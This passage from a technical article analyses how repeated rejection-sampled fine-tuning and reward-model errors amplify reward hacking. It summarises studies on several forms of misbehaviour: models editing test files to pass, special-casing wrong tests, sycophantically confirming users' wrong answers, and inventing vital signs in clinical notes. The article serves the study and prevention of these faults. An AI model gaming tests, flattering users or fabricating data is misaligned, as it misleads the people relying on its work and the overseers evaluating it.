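For best-of-n, let u be a percentile of the scores under the original model. After one round, an answer falls below u with probability uⁿ. In the second round, all n draws fall below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). After K rounds the probability is u^(n^K), the same as after a single round of best-of-n^K. Three rounds of best-of-10 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-1,000.

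Random acceptance also becomes more selective over repeated rounds. Each round multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), so K rounds have the same effect as one round with β/K. In the earlier case, where 1% of outputs were bad and scored one point higher than the good ones, one round with β = 1 raised the share of bad outputs to 2.7%. Five rounds would raise it to 60%, and ten rounds to more than 99%.

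The table continues the rare-hack example, in which hacks make up 1% of the original model's answers and get the highest scores.

| Gate | Hack share after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | KL divergence after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold that first accepts 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.30 nats |
| Top 10% of the current answers | 10% | 100% | 100% | 6.91 nats |
| Best-of-10 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 5.91 nats |

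After one round, the three gates look equally safe. By the second round, the top-10% gate accepts only hacks, because hacks are now exactly the highest-scoring tenth of the model's outputs.

The fixed threshold stops the hack share from growing, but it also stops the model from improving. A developer who wants further gains has to raise the threshold, and the final threshold then determines the result, because any answer that scores above 0.9 would also have passed at 0.7 and 0.8.

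A developer can also make a threshold relative to the current model without intending to. Balashankar and colleagues replaced each score with its rank among the scores of answers from the model before training. A cut-off at the 90th percentile stays fixed if the developer keeps those reference answers, but it accepts the top tenth of current answers every round if the developer draws new reference answers from the latest model each time. Adjusting a raw threshold to keep the acceptance rate steady has the same effect.

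### Strict selection from few draws

Over-optimisation under best-of-n usually takes many draws, but repeated rounds reach it with far fewer. The next table combines the equivalence above with the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues. It uses the invented reward model from earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, whose true reward peaks at n = 147. Each round uses best-of-4.

| Rounds | Draws per prompt in total | Equivalent single round | KL divergence | Gold reward |
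|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | best-of-4 | 0.64 nats | 0.64 |
| 2 | 8 | best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | 0.90 |
| 3 | 12 | best-of-64 | 3.17 nats | 0.99 |
| 4 | 16 | best-of-256 | 4.55 nats | 1.00 |
| 6 | 24 | best-of-4,096 | 7.32 nats | 0.88 |
| 8 | 32 | best-of-65,536 | 10.09 nats | 0.65 |

The true reward peaks between the third and fourth rounds, after fewer than 16 draws per prompt. By the eighth round it has fallen back to about its level after the first, though the proxy reward has risen throughout. A developer who looked only at n would have no reason to expect this decline, because best-of-4 seems like a mild filter.

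The law describes selection from a single fixed model, so these figures show what would happen over repeated rounds if training added no errors and the reward model never changed.

### Calibration after the model has changed

Selecting answers by score doesn't by itself change the relative probabilities of answers to the same prompt that have the same score, so the average true reward at each score stays the same for that prompt. If a reward model is calibrated within each prompt and training is perfect, it therefore stays calibrated for any number of rounds.

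Calibration over the whole pool isn't preserved in the same way. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, 60% of the answers that scored 0.6 were acceptable before training. After training, the reward model still scores all of the model's answers at 0.6, and they all pass the gate in the next round, but only 45% of them are acceptable.

Errors in a small part of the score range also matter more with each round. Suppose a reward model scores hacks at 1.0, although none are acceptable, and is accurate about everything else. When 1% of answers are hacks, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.01. After a round that keeps the top 10%, the ECE on the new model's answers is 0.10, and after a second round it is 1.00. The reward model has not changed, but the fine-tuned model now produces only hacks.

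Training can also change the meaning of a score directly, if some features of the accepted answers are easier to learn than others. In the earlier Gaussian example, half the raw score was a calibrated estimate of the true reward, and the accepted top 10% averaged 1.24 points of true reward and 1.24 points of error. Suppose the error is mostly a bonus for length. A model can easily learn to write longer answers, but it may learn only half of what made the accepted answers good. Its new answers then average 0.62 points of true reward and 1.24 points of error. If they vary as much as before, the average true reward at raw score r is

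r/2 − 0.31.

The old map still gives r/2, so it overstates the average true reward by 0.31 at every score. At the original cut-off of 1.81, the true reward now averages 0.60 instead of 0.91. If the model had learned both parts equally well, the old map would still be right.

This kind of drift is hard to see from the scores, which rise as the developer hopes. It shows up only when people judge the new model's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that reward models overrated language models trained with preference optimisation, which is what one would expect if such drift were common, but they didn't follow any model through successive rounds.

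### Imperfect fit and small samples

Real training rarely reaches the filtered distribution in one round. Suppose it gets halfway, so that half of the new model's answers follow the accepted samples and half follow the old model. In the rare-hack example with a fixed threshold, 55% of answers pass in the second round, and hacks make up 5.5% of all answers. After another round, these figures are 77.5% and 7.75%. Later rounds only bring the model closer to the first round's filtered distribution, and hacks remain 10% of the passing answers throughout.

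With the top-10% gate, the same half-finished training only delays the point at which every accepted answer is a hack. Hacks make up 10% of the accepted answers in the first round, 55% in the second and 100% in the third.

Small samples add random drift. If a developer trains on four accepted answers per prompt and the model memorises them, the chance that two of its answers to the same prompt are of different kinds falls by a quarter each round, on average. After ten rounds, that chance is about 6% of its original value. Under a fixed threshold, the hack share would still average 10% over many prompts, but about one prompt in ten would end up with only hacks and the rest with none. A developer who spot-checks a few prompts could easily miss this.

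Restarting from the original model each round can limit accumulated training errors. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a method that samples from the latest model but always fine-tunes the base model on the results, to reduce over-fitting to the task. This doesn't undo the selection from earlier rounds, because the samples already reflect it. If the model learned the samples perfectly, starting from the base model or the latest model would give the same result. The method uses right-or-wrong rewards, so every threshold between 0 and 1 accepts the same samples, and the developer can't tighten selection by raising the threshold.

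### Rising thresholds in machine translation

An early experiment with repeated rounds showed the proxy reward and human judgement diverging. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) trained translation models at Google DeepMind with a learned reward model that scores a translation without a reference translation. In the Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each sentence. In the several Improve steps that follow, the developer fine-tunes on the translations that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the smaller set that remains.

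With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the thresholds came from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The first threshold after each Grow step also had to exceed the average reward of the current data. That average rises as the model improves, so the threshold depends partly on the model's current performance.

The table shows the average reward for German-to-English translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

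| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on the original data | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after each | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

People also rated translations from 0 to 6. They rated every variant of ReST above the supervised model, so the gains in reward partly reflected better translations. But the variants ranked differently by human rating than by reward. Human ratings were highest with one Grow step, although a second raised the reward further.

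Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward model, which they found became less reliable as the translation model moved further from the one that produced the original data. They suggest fine-tuning the reward model between Grow steps on human labels for the latest translations, but they did not test this and treated the reward model's reliability as a separate problem.

After three Improve steps, picking the best of 200 translations from the model brought the reward to its maximum of 1, higher than for the human reference translations. At that point the reward can't distinguish between the top translations. However, overlap with the reference translations (BLEU) didn't change under ReST, while it fell by nearly 8 points under online reinforcement learning. ReST kept the original human translations that passed the same filter in its training data, which may have kept the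 model from producing stranger outputs.

The paper also describes the original form of RAFT, which accepts a fixed share of each round's samples, choosing those with the highest rewards. This form is a relative gate, so it tightens over repeated rounds. When developers use the name RAFT for training on every answer that a checker marks as correct, the gate is fixed.

Reinforcement learning shows a loosely similar pattern when the reward barely distinguishes between answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained models on a reward computed from their own answers. On the full set of mathematics problems, held-out accuracy eventually dropped suddenly and the KL divergence jumped. On the easiest third of the problems, this didn't happen, even after three passes through the data. The paper suggests that the average reward on these easier problems was already close to 1, so the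 model had little to learn from. A fixed threshold that nearly every answer passes would similarly leave a model with little to learn from.

### When selection increases misbehaviour

Repeated selection can also make a fault more common if the reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers that have it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) works out when this happens for best-of-k. Let η(s) be the share of answers with score s that show some misbehaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. If η never falls as the score rises, keeping the highest-scoring of k answers never makes the misbehaviour rarer, and neither does increasing k. This is because the highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score, so its average η is at least as high. If η never rises with the score, the opposite holds.

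Suppose the share of flattering answers rises evenly from 10% at the bottom of the scale to 30% at the top. A single draw is flattering 20% of the time, and a best-of-4 pick is flattering 26% of the time. Three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-64, which gives 29.7%. Selection alone can't push the rate above 30%, the share at the top of the scale, so a weak association between score and fault has a limited effect even over many rounds.

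Africa and Mani, both at the UK AI Security Institute, then tested what happens in actual training. They fine-tuned open models to each show one of four faults. Some models exploited flaws in how a task was graded. Others showed emergent misalignment, which means broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of harmful examples such as risky financial advice. A third group relied on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, and a fourth was sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. They mostly studied methods in which a model selects or revises its own outputs.

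The researchers also ran ordinary rejection-sampled fine-tuning on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. Each faulty model wrote several answers per prompt, an independently trained reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the faulty model on the picks. The last column comes from a separate control experiment that trained the same four models on one answer per prompt, with no selection. Changes are in percentage points.

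| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Average change | p-value | Average change without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the grading | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 0.263 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 0.041 | −0.8 |
| Misleading cues | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 0.503 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 0.0004 | −0.7 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if increases and decreases were equally likely. Only the result for sycophancy remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The first three faults changed about as much without selection as with it, so the reward model probably contributed little to those changes. Training on the model's own outputs seems to have caused most of them.

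The evidence on sycophancy is stronger, but it doesn't show how much the reward model added. The average increase was only 1.5 points. The count also treats runs with no change as increases, which could matter because the sycophantic models in the study already confirmed about 78% of wrong answers on average before this training. Sycophancy decreased in 6 of 20 runs without selection, compared with 2 with selection, and that difference could be chance. The control also used the model's most likely answer instead of random draws, so selection wasn't the only difference.

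Other results in the paper suggest that the score often has little connection with the fault. In most of the cases that Africa and Mani plotted, η varied by less than 10 percentage points across the range of scores. When they varied k for three methods that use a model's own scores or a general ranking model, misbehaviour didn't change steadily with k. In one method, where the model graded its own answers, exploitation of the grading fell by 22.0% without selection and by 7.3% with best-of-16.

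The results also depended on the starting model. Averaged over five of the selection and revision methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model but barely changed (−0.2 points) in the instruction-trained version. In a small test on two 70-billion-parameter models, exploitation of the grading increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, although it had mostly fallen in smaller models. Developers therefore can't assume a gate that was harmless on one model will be harmless on a larger one.

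Every run in the study used a single round of rejection-sampled fine-tuning, so the study gives no direct evidence about whether effects compound over repeated rounds. The researchers also built the faults in deliberately, and naturally occurring faults may respond differently.

### Faults that the reward model favours on many prompts

A fine-tuned model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one accepted hack can spread to others. In the toy experiment by Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning reduced the hack share when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one multiplication problem, but not when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

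When the wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the ten runs ended with hack shares from 2% to 56%, compared with 12.8% at the start. Other training methods gave a clearer increase. When the researchers sampled answers in groups and used GRPO, as developers do with real language models, the hack share rose by 66 percentage points. To check that shared parameters were responsible, they gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems where a wrong answer was accepted then made almost no difference.

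A simplified version of their analysis explains the pattern. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer h with the same probability p_h on every prompt, the checker accepts h on a share u of the prompts, and a share V of all answers passes. Reinforcement learning weights a passing answer by 1 − V and a failing one by −V, so the net push on h is proportional to

p_h · [u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V] = p_h · (u − V).

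The model learns to avoid a hack if the share of prompts on which it passes is below the overall pass rate V. A hack that passes on every prompt becomes more common until every answer passes. Because V rises during training, a hack can become more common early on and less common later.

Rejection-sampled fine-tuning gives failing answers no weight, but its first training step has the same effect on average. Accepted copies of h raise its probability in proportion to u · p_h. Because probabilities must sum to one, every accepted answer also lowers the probability of all other answers to its prompt, which lowers h's probability in proportion to V · p_h. The net effect is again p_h · (u − V).

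The two methods diverge after that. Reinforcement learning draws new answers as the model changes, so the probability of a hack h with u below V keeps falling until it is almost zero. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning keeps training on answers drawn from the old model. The upward push on h stays the same while the downward push weakens as h becomes rarer, so the probability of h settles at its share of the accepted answers, u · p_h / V.

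With p_h = 5% and V = 50%, a hack that passes on every prompt rises to 10% after the first round and stays there after a second round with the same gate. A hack that passes on a quarter of the prompts falls to 2.5% after the first round and, if all the other answers are now correct, to 0.6% after the second. New samples therefore restore part of the protection that reinforcement learning provides, but only against faults that the gate rejects on some prompts. This calculation assumes the model can't distinguish the prompts where the gate accepts the hack. If it can, the hack may persist on those prompts.

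A reward model that overrates length or a confident tone probably does so on most prompts, which would put its u close to 1, the unfavourable end. The number of errors is then a poor guide to the danger. Li and colleagues compared two corrections to their checker that removed equally many wrong answers. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and 90.9% when they removed wrong answers scattered across problems. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 percentage points. The network had only about 100,000 parameters and could give just 100 different answers, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not establish how large the effect would be in a real language model.

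*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a much larger effect in real language models, where the hack, editing the test file, works on any task. The study fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 sample solutions, of which 1.2% were hacks, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models started with hacking rates near zero but learned to exploit the reward within 100 training steps. For two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the rate peaked at 80% to 90% during training and was above 96% in the final evaluation. Without the initial fine-tuning, the same models didn't learn to hack.

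Few gates based on a learned score are likely to keep the hack share as low as 1.2%. Developers commonly use rejection-sampled fine-tuning to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, so hacking that is too rare to notice in the first stage may become the model's main behaviour in the second.

### Hacking learned from hack-free samples

A perfect gate doesn't guarantee a safe result either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) removed every hack from a set of training samples and still produced a model that hacked more often.

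They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
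2. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and discarded any hacks that remained.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions, with the system prompt removed.

The final training set had only 146 samples. A language model first checked it for hacks, and one of the researchers then read many of the samples and removed two or three hacks the model had missed.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. Leaving the system prompt in place during training reduced hacking, as one would expect. No accepted solution was a hack, so under perfect training neither model would ever hack. The increase must therefore come from how the model generalised from the samples.

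The likely cause is that the model also learned to copy the reasoning before each solution. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included a plan to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In these samples, the model considered the tests and then solved the problem honestly. The fine-tuned model apparently learned to think about passing the tests even without being told to, and sometimes acted on it.

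Training other models on the same samples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Every model still hacked more than it did after training with the system prompt left in. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the samples, so the text may also carry traces that affect only the model that wrote it.

Readers of the post reasonably objected that discarding hacks might leave mainly problems that are hard to hack, on which even a model inclined to hack would give an honest solution. Drawing ten solutions per problem reduces this bias but may not remove it. One reader suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning to test the proposed cause directly, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable. They had confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and thought it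 was almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

The increase depended on changing the prompt between sampling and training. Developers do this for legitimate reasons, such as teaching a model to behave as if it had been given a detailed instruction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a later study, made the opposite change. It sampled under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and trained as if the prompt had permitted it, which reduced the misbehaviour that models learned from flawed rewards.

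A guard that scores only the final answer can't detect when a model reasons about the tests, so calibrating its score can't help with this fault. Each round would draw its samples from a model that reasons about the tests a little more than the last one did, and the guard would pass all of its honest solutions, regardless of the reasoning behind them.

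## Stronger guards and what they change

The guards described so far use one reward model that stays fixed after training. A developer can strengthen such a guard by combining several reward models, retraining the reward model against the answers it selects, or collecting new human labels on the answers that selection is likely to favour. These methods target different errors, so they leave different hacks in the training data.

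### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If one of them overrates an answer by accident, the others probably don't, so disagreement between them is a warning sign. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the last subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

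combined score = mean − λ · variance.

In this invented example, five reward models score two thank-you notes, and λ is 0.5.

| Note | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.2, 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Flattering | 6.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.8, 1.0 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n with the mean would select the flattering note because a single score of 6.0 outweighs the other four. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the honest note higher.

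Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

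The experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. In the range tested, the gold reward never declined when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalizing variance, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

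Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't remove it without a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. When the language model trained on the mean of noisy proxies, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the model towards answers that only some proxies overrated.

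This design suits ensembles because randomly flipped labels don't favour any kind of answer, so the members were unlikely to overrate the same ones. But human annotators can have consistent tastes, and every member trained on their choices can learn them.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles trained on human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between runs. They then turned each pretrained model into five reward models, so that they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. To make the members' scores comparable, they added a penalty on the sum of each pair's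 scores, which *RewardUQ* later adopted.

Reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons would often select different answers for the training data. The 25 largest models for summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4% on these comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with separate pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

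Ensembles of five reward models improved selection. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it could share the ensembles' errors. But a general language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons also rated the ensembles above single models.

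Under reinforcement learning, several hacks survived even in ensembles with separate pretraining:

- In the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. It was about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the source text doubled too.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

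Training amplified the annotators' slight preference for length and copying. The annotators had shown no preference for lists, so the reward models must have learned to score lists higher without direct support from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the answers they were trained on but poorly on answers far from these, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than best-of-n did, so mild selection may produce weaker versions of these hacks.

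The two studies are consistent if ensembles remove accidental errors but leave shared ones. The remaining over-optimisation would then consist of answers that every member overrates, which look safe because the members disagree little about them.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for the effect of shared errors. Suppose m models each compare a right answer with a wrong one. The score gap in favour of the right answer has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the gaps of any two models have a correlation of η. The best weighted combination then picks the right answer with probability

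Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table uses σ = 1.

| Correlation between models | One model | Five models | Very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 86% | 87% |

With a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of models gains only three points over a single one.

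Ensembles that use less compute may have more correlated errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on combining specialised reward models, describes some ensembles that attach several scoring heads to one shared network and others that train small adapters on it. The adapters protected better against reward hacking than the separate heads. The members of both designs share their pretraining, as in the less diverse of the two ensemble types that Eisenstein and colleagues compared.

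### When a separate veto model helps

A veto model is a second guard that can reject answers the first one accepted but can't restore answers the first one rejected. Its value depends on whether it rejects the hacks that got past the first guard.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good and 100 are hacks. Each guard, used alone, accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of hacks.

| Guards | Good answers accepted | Hacks accepted | Hack share |
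|---|---|---|---|
| First guard only | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| With a veto model whose errors are independent | 729 | 4 | 0.5% |
| With a veto model that accepts the same hacks | 729 | 20 | 2.7% |

In the second row, the veto model accepts 20% of the remaining 20 hacks. In the third row, it accepts all of them, although it still accepts 20% of hacks overall. It also rejects 81 more good answers, so adding it raises the hack share.

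A veto lowers the hack share only if it accepts a smaller proportion of the remaining hacks than of the remaining good answers. To check this, a developer can run the veto model on a human-labeled sample of answers that passed the first guard. Testing it on all hacks would give 20% in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell them apart.

The veto's errors are more likely to be independent of the first guard's if the veto uses information that the first guard doesn't have. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may also give too high a score to the long, confident answer that water boils at 85 °C on Everest. A program that looks up the figure would reject the answer, however well written.

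Even a good veto may only delay over-optimisation if a relative gate runs for several rounds. In the earlier rare-hack example, the gate that keeps the top 10% accepted only hacks by the second round. If a veto model first rejects 80% of the hacks and no good answers, and the gate keeps the top 10% of what remains, hacks make up 2% of accepted answers in the first round, 20% in the second and 100% in the third. The share grows because the fine-tuned model learns to write more of the hacks that pass both guards.

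With a fixed threshold that initially accepts 10% of the answers, the same veto lowers the hack share from 10% to 2.2%. If training is perfect, the share stays at 2.2% in later rounds.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain a single reward model to give lower scores to the answers it selects, unless the human comparisons support them. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

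1. Draw n answers to each prompt from a language model, and select the one with the highest current score.
2. Draw another answer from a reference model, which has had only supervised training.
3. Calculate the loss, which is the selected answer's score minus the reference answer's score, plus w times the ordinary loss on human comparisons.
4. Change the reward model slightly to reduce this loss.

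The first part of the loss pushes the selected answer's score down, and the second counteracts this if a lower score would contradict the comparisons. An answer that scores highly by accident has little support in the data, so its score falls until it is no longer selected. The experiments used a weight w of 10. The method needs no new human labels.

A simplified case shows what this does to calibration. Suppose the selected answers are always detailed, the reference answers are always brief, and every comparison is between a detailed answer and a brief one. People prefer the detailed answer 73% of the time. An ordinary reward model learns a score gap of 1, which predicts exactly 73%. With the extra term, the loss is lowest when

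sigmoid(gap) = 0.73 − 1/w = 0.63,

so the gap shrinks to 0.53. The reward model is now underconfident by 10 points about the answers it selects. If only a fifth of the comparisons were of this kind, the downward push would count five times as much relative to the evidence. The gap would then fall to about zero, where detailed answers lose their advantage.

PET therefore gives up some calibration to make selection safer. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change how answers rank. But it doesn't make a fixed threshold meaningful, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither part of the loss.

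Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward model of the same class, provided that the comparisons cover the answers that other model would select. The bound on the possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible score. This factor is about 445 for R = 3 and 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem shows why more data helps but rarely gives a useful number.

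The experiments used language and reward models of 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter model judged how often the summaries were better than ones written by a person. The first test compared best-of-n using each of the two kinds of reward model.

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
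| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The pessimistic reward model did better at every n, but its lead fell from almost 10 points to less than 3. The ordinary reward model was still improving at n = 128, so this test shows better selection but provides little evidence about over-optimisation.

Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty caused over-optimisation. Before this training, the supervised model's summaries beat human ones 25.6% of the time.

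| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the model, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the highest win rate in the table. Training on the ordinary reward with the penalty came within 0.6 points of that, so on this task PET replaced an existing safeguard but barely improved on it. The results cover only each model's quality at the end of training, so they don't show whether that quality had peaked earlier.

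On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET made a larger difference. Its continuations had an average 98.3% probability of being positive, compared with 91.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the best rival method. The same model labelled the training comparisons and scored the final results, so the labels couldn't contain the errors that human annotators make.

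Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has no KL penalty, so a reward model that stays reliable without one could be more useful there. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, because they selected answers with best-of-n but didn't train a model on them. They also left out Huang and colleagues' pessimistic gate, because they could draw only 64 answers per prompt instead of 8,192.

PET can't correct an error that the comparisons support. If annotators often preferred confident answers with wrong facts, lowering the scores of such answers would increase the loss on the annotators' choices. The errors that remain after pessimistic training are therefore mostly the annotators' own mistakes.

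### Placing labels where selection will lead

Correcting those mistakes takes better labels, and a developer can usually afford only a few. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, a method for choosing which answers an expert should judge before the developer corrects the score and trains on it.

Let h be the true reward and r the corrected score. They assume that training against r has the same effect as random acceptance with β = 1/b, so a larger b means stronger selection. The regret is the shortfall compared with selecting by h itself, measured as the true reward minus 1/b for each nat of KL divergence. They prove that

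regret ≤ (b/2) · C · Var(h − r).

The last factor is the variance of the remaining error over the distribution the labelled answers come from. An error that is the same for every answer doesn't count, since it doesn't affect selection. The coverage factor C measures how much more common an answer can become after training than it was among the labelled answers. It is the largest such ratio over all answers and all models on the path between selection by r and selection by h.

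In the earlier case, 1% of outputs were bad but scored one point higher than the good ones, and b = 4.6 makes half of the trained model's outputs bad. If the expert labels ordinary outputs of the old model, C is 0.5/0.01, or 50, so even a small remaining error can do great harm. If half of the labelled outputs were bad, C would be only 2. The error is also harder to find among ordinary outputs, because a random sample of 50 contains no bad ones 61% of the time.

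The difference persists when there are many kinds of bad output. If a correction fixes only the outputs the expert has labelled, and there are K different bad ones, envelope sampling needs on the order of K log K labels. Ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε times as many, where ε is the share of outputs that are bad, so it needs roughly a hundred times as many when that share is 1%. No other way of choosing which outputs to label can do much better than K log K.

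In practice, the method works as follows:

1. Train a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw answers from the copy, and keep each one with a probability that is higher if the copy was less likely to write it.
3. Have an expert label the answers that remain.
4. Correct the judge, then train the original model against the corrected version.

Training the copy exposes answers the judge overrates. The second step adds variety, so the expert also sees answers the copy rarely writes. The exact probabilities depend on how common each answer could become under any plausible true reward. Choosing them this way minimises the largest possible C.

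"Plausible" here means close to the judge's score. The theory assumes that both the true reward and the corrected score differ from the judge's score by no more than a chosen amount. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this assumption. It is also least likely to hold for badly overrated hacks, where a guard is most dangerous, because the judge's score is far above the true reward.

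### Clinical notes and sycophantic answers

Dandapanthula and colleagues first tested the method on notes that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored how complete each note was. It gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, even if the smaller model had invented them.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial language model, in place of a physician. It assessed eight notes, either ordinary or chosen by envelope sampling, and a related model used its assessments to rewrite the judge's scoring rules. The researchers then trained the note-writing model by preference optimisation for up to 128 updates and averaged the results over three runs.

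| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented this hack at the training lengths tested. Measured quality was almost the same as before training, so the main benefit was avoiding harm. The labels on ordinary notes also led to rules against unsupported claims, but those rules only capped or reduced the score for invented vital signs. The rules based on envelope samples gave such notes the minimum score for that item.

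No physicians took part, and the evaluation covered only 16 conversations. Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge AI, a clinical-AI company. An independent replication with physicians as judges would make the result more convincing.

The second experiment concerned sycophancy. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, choosing between the right answer and the user's. The same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, served as the judge. The researchers corrected the judge by replacing its scores on labelled answers with the truth, then calculated the outcome of training exactly.

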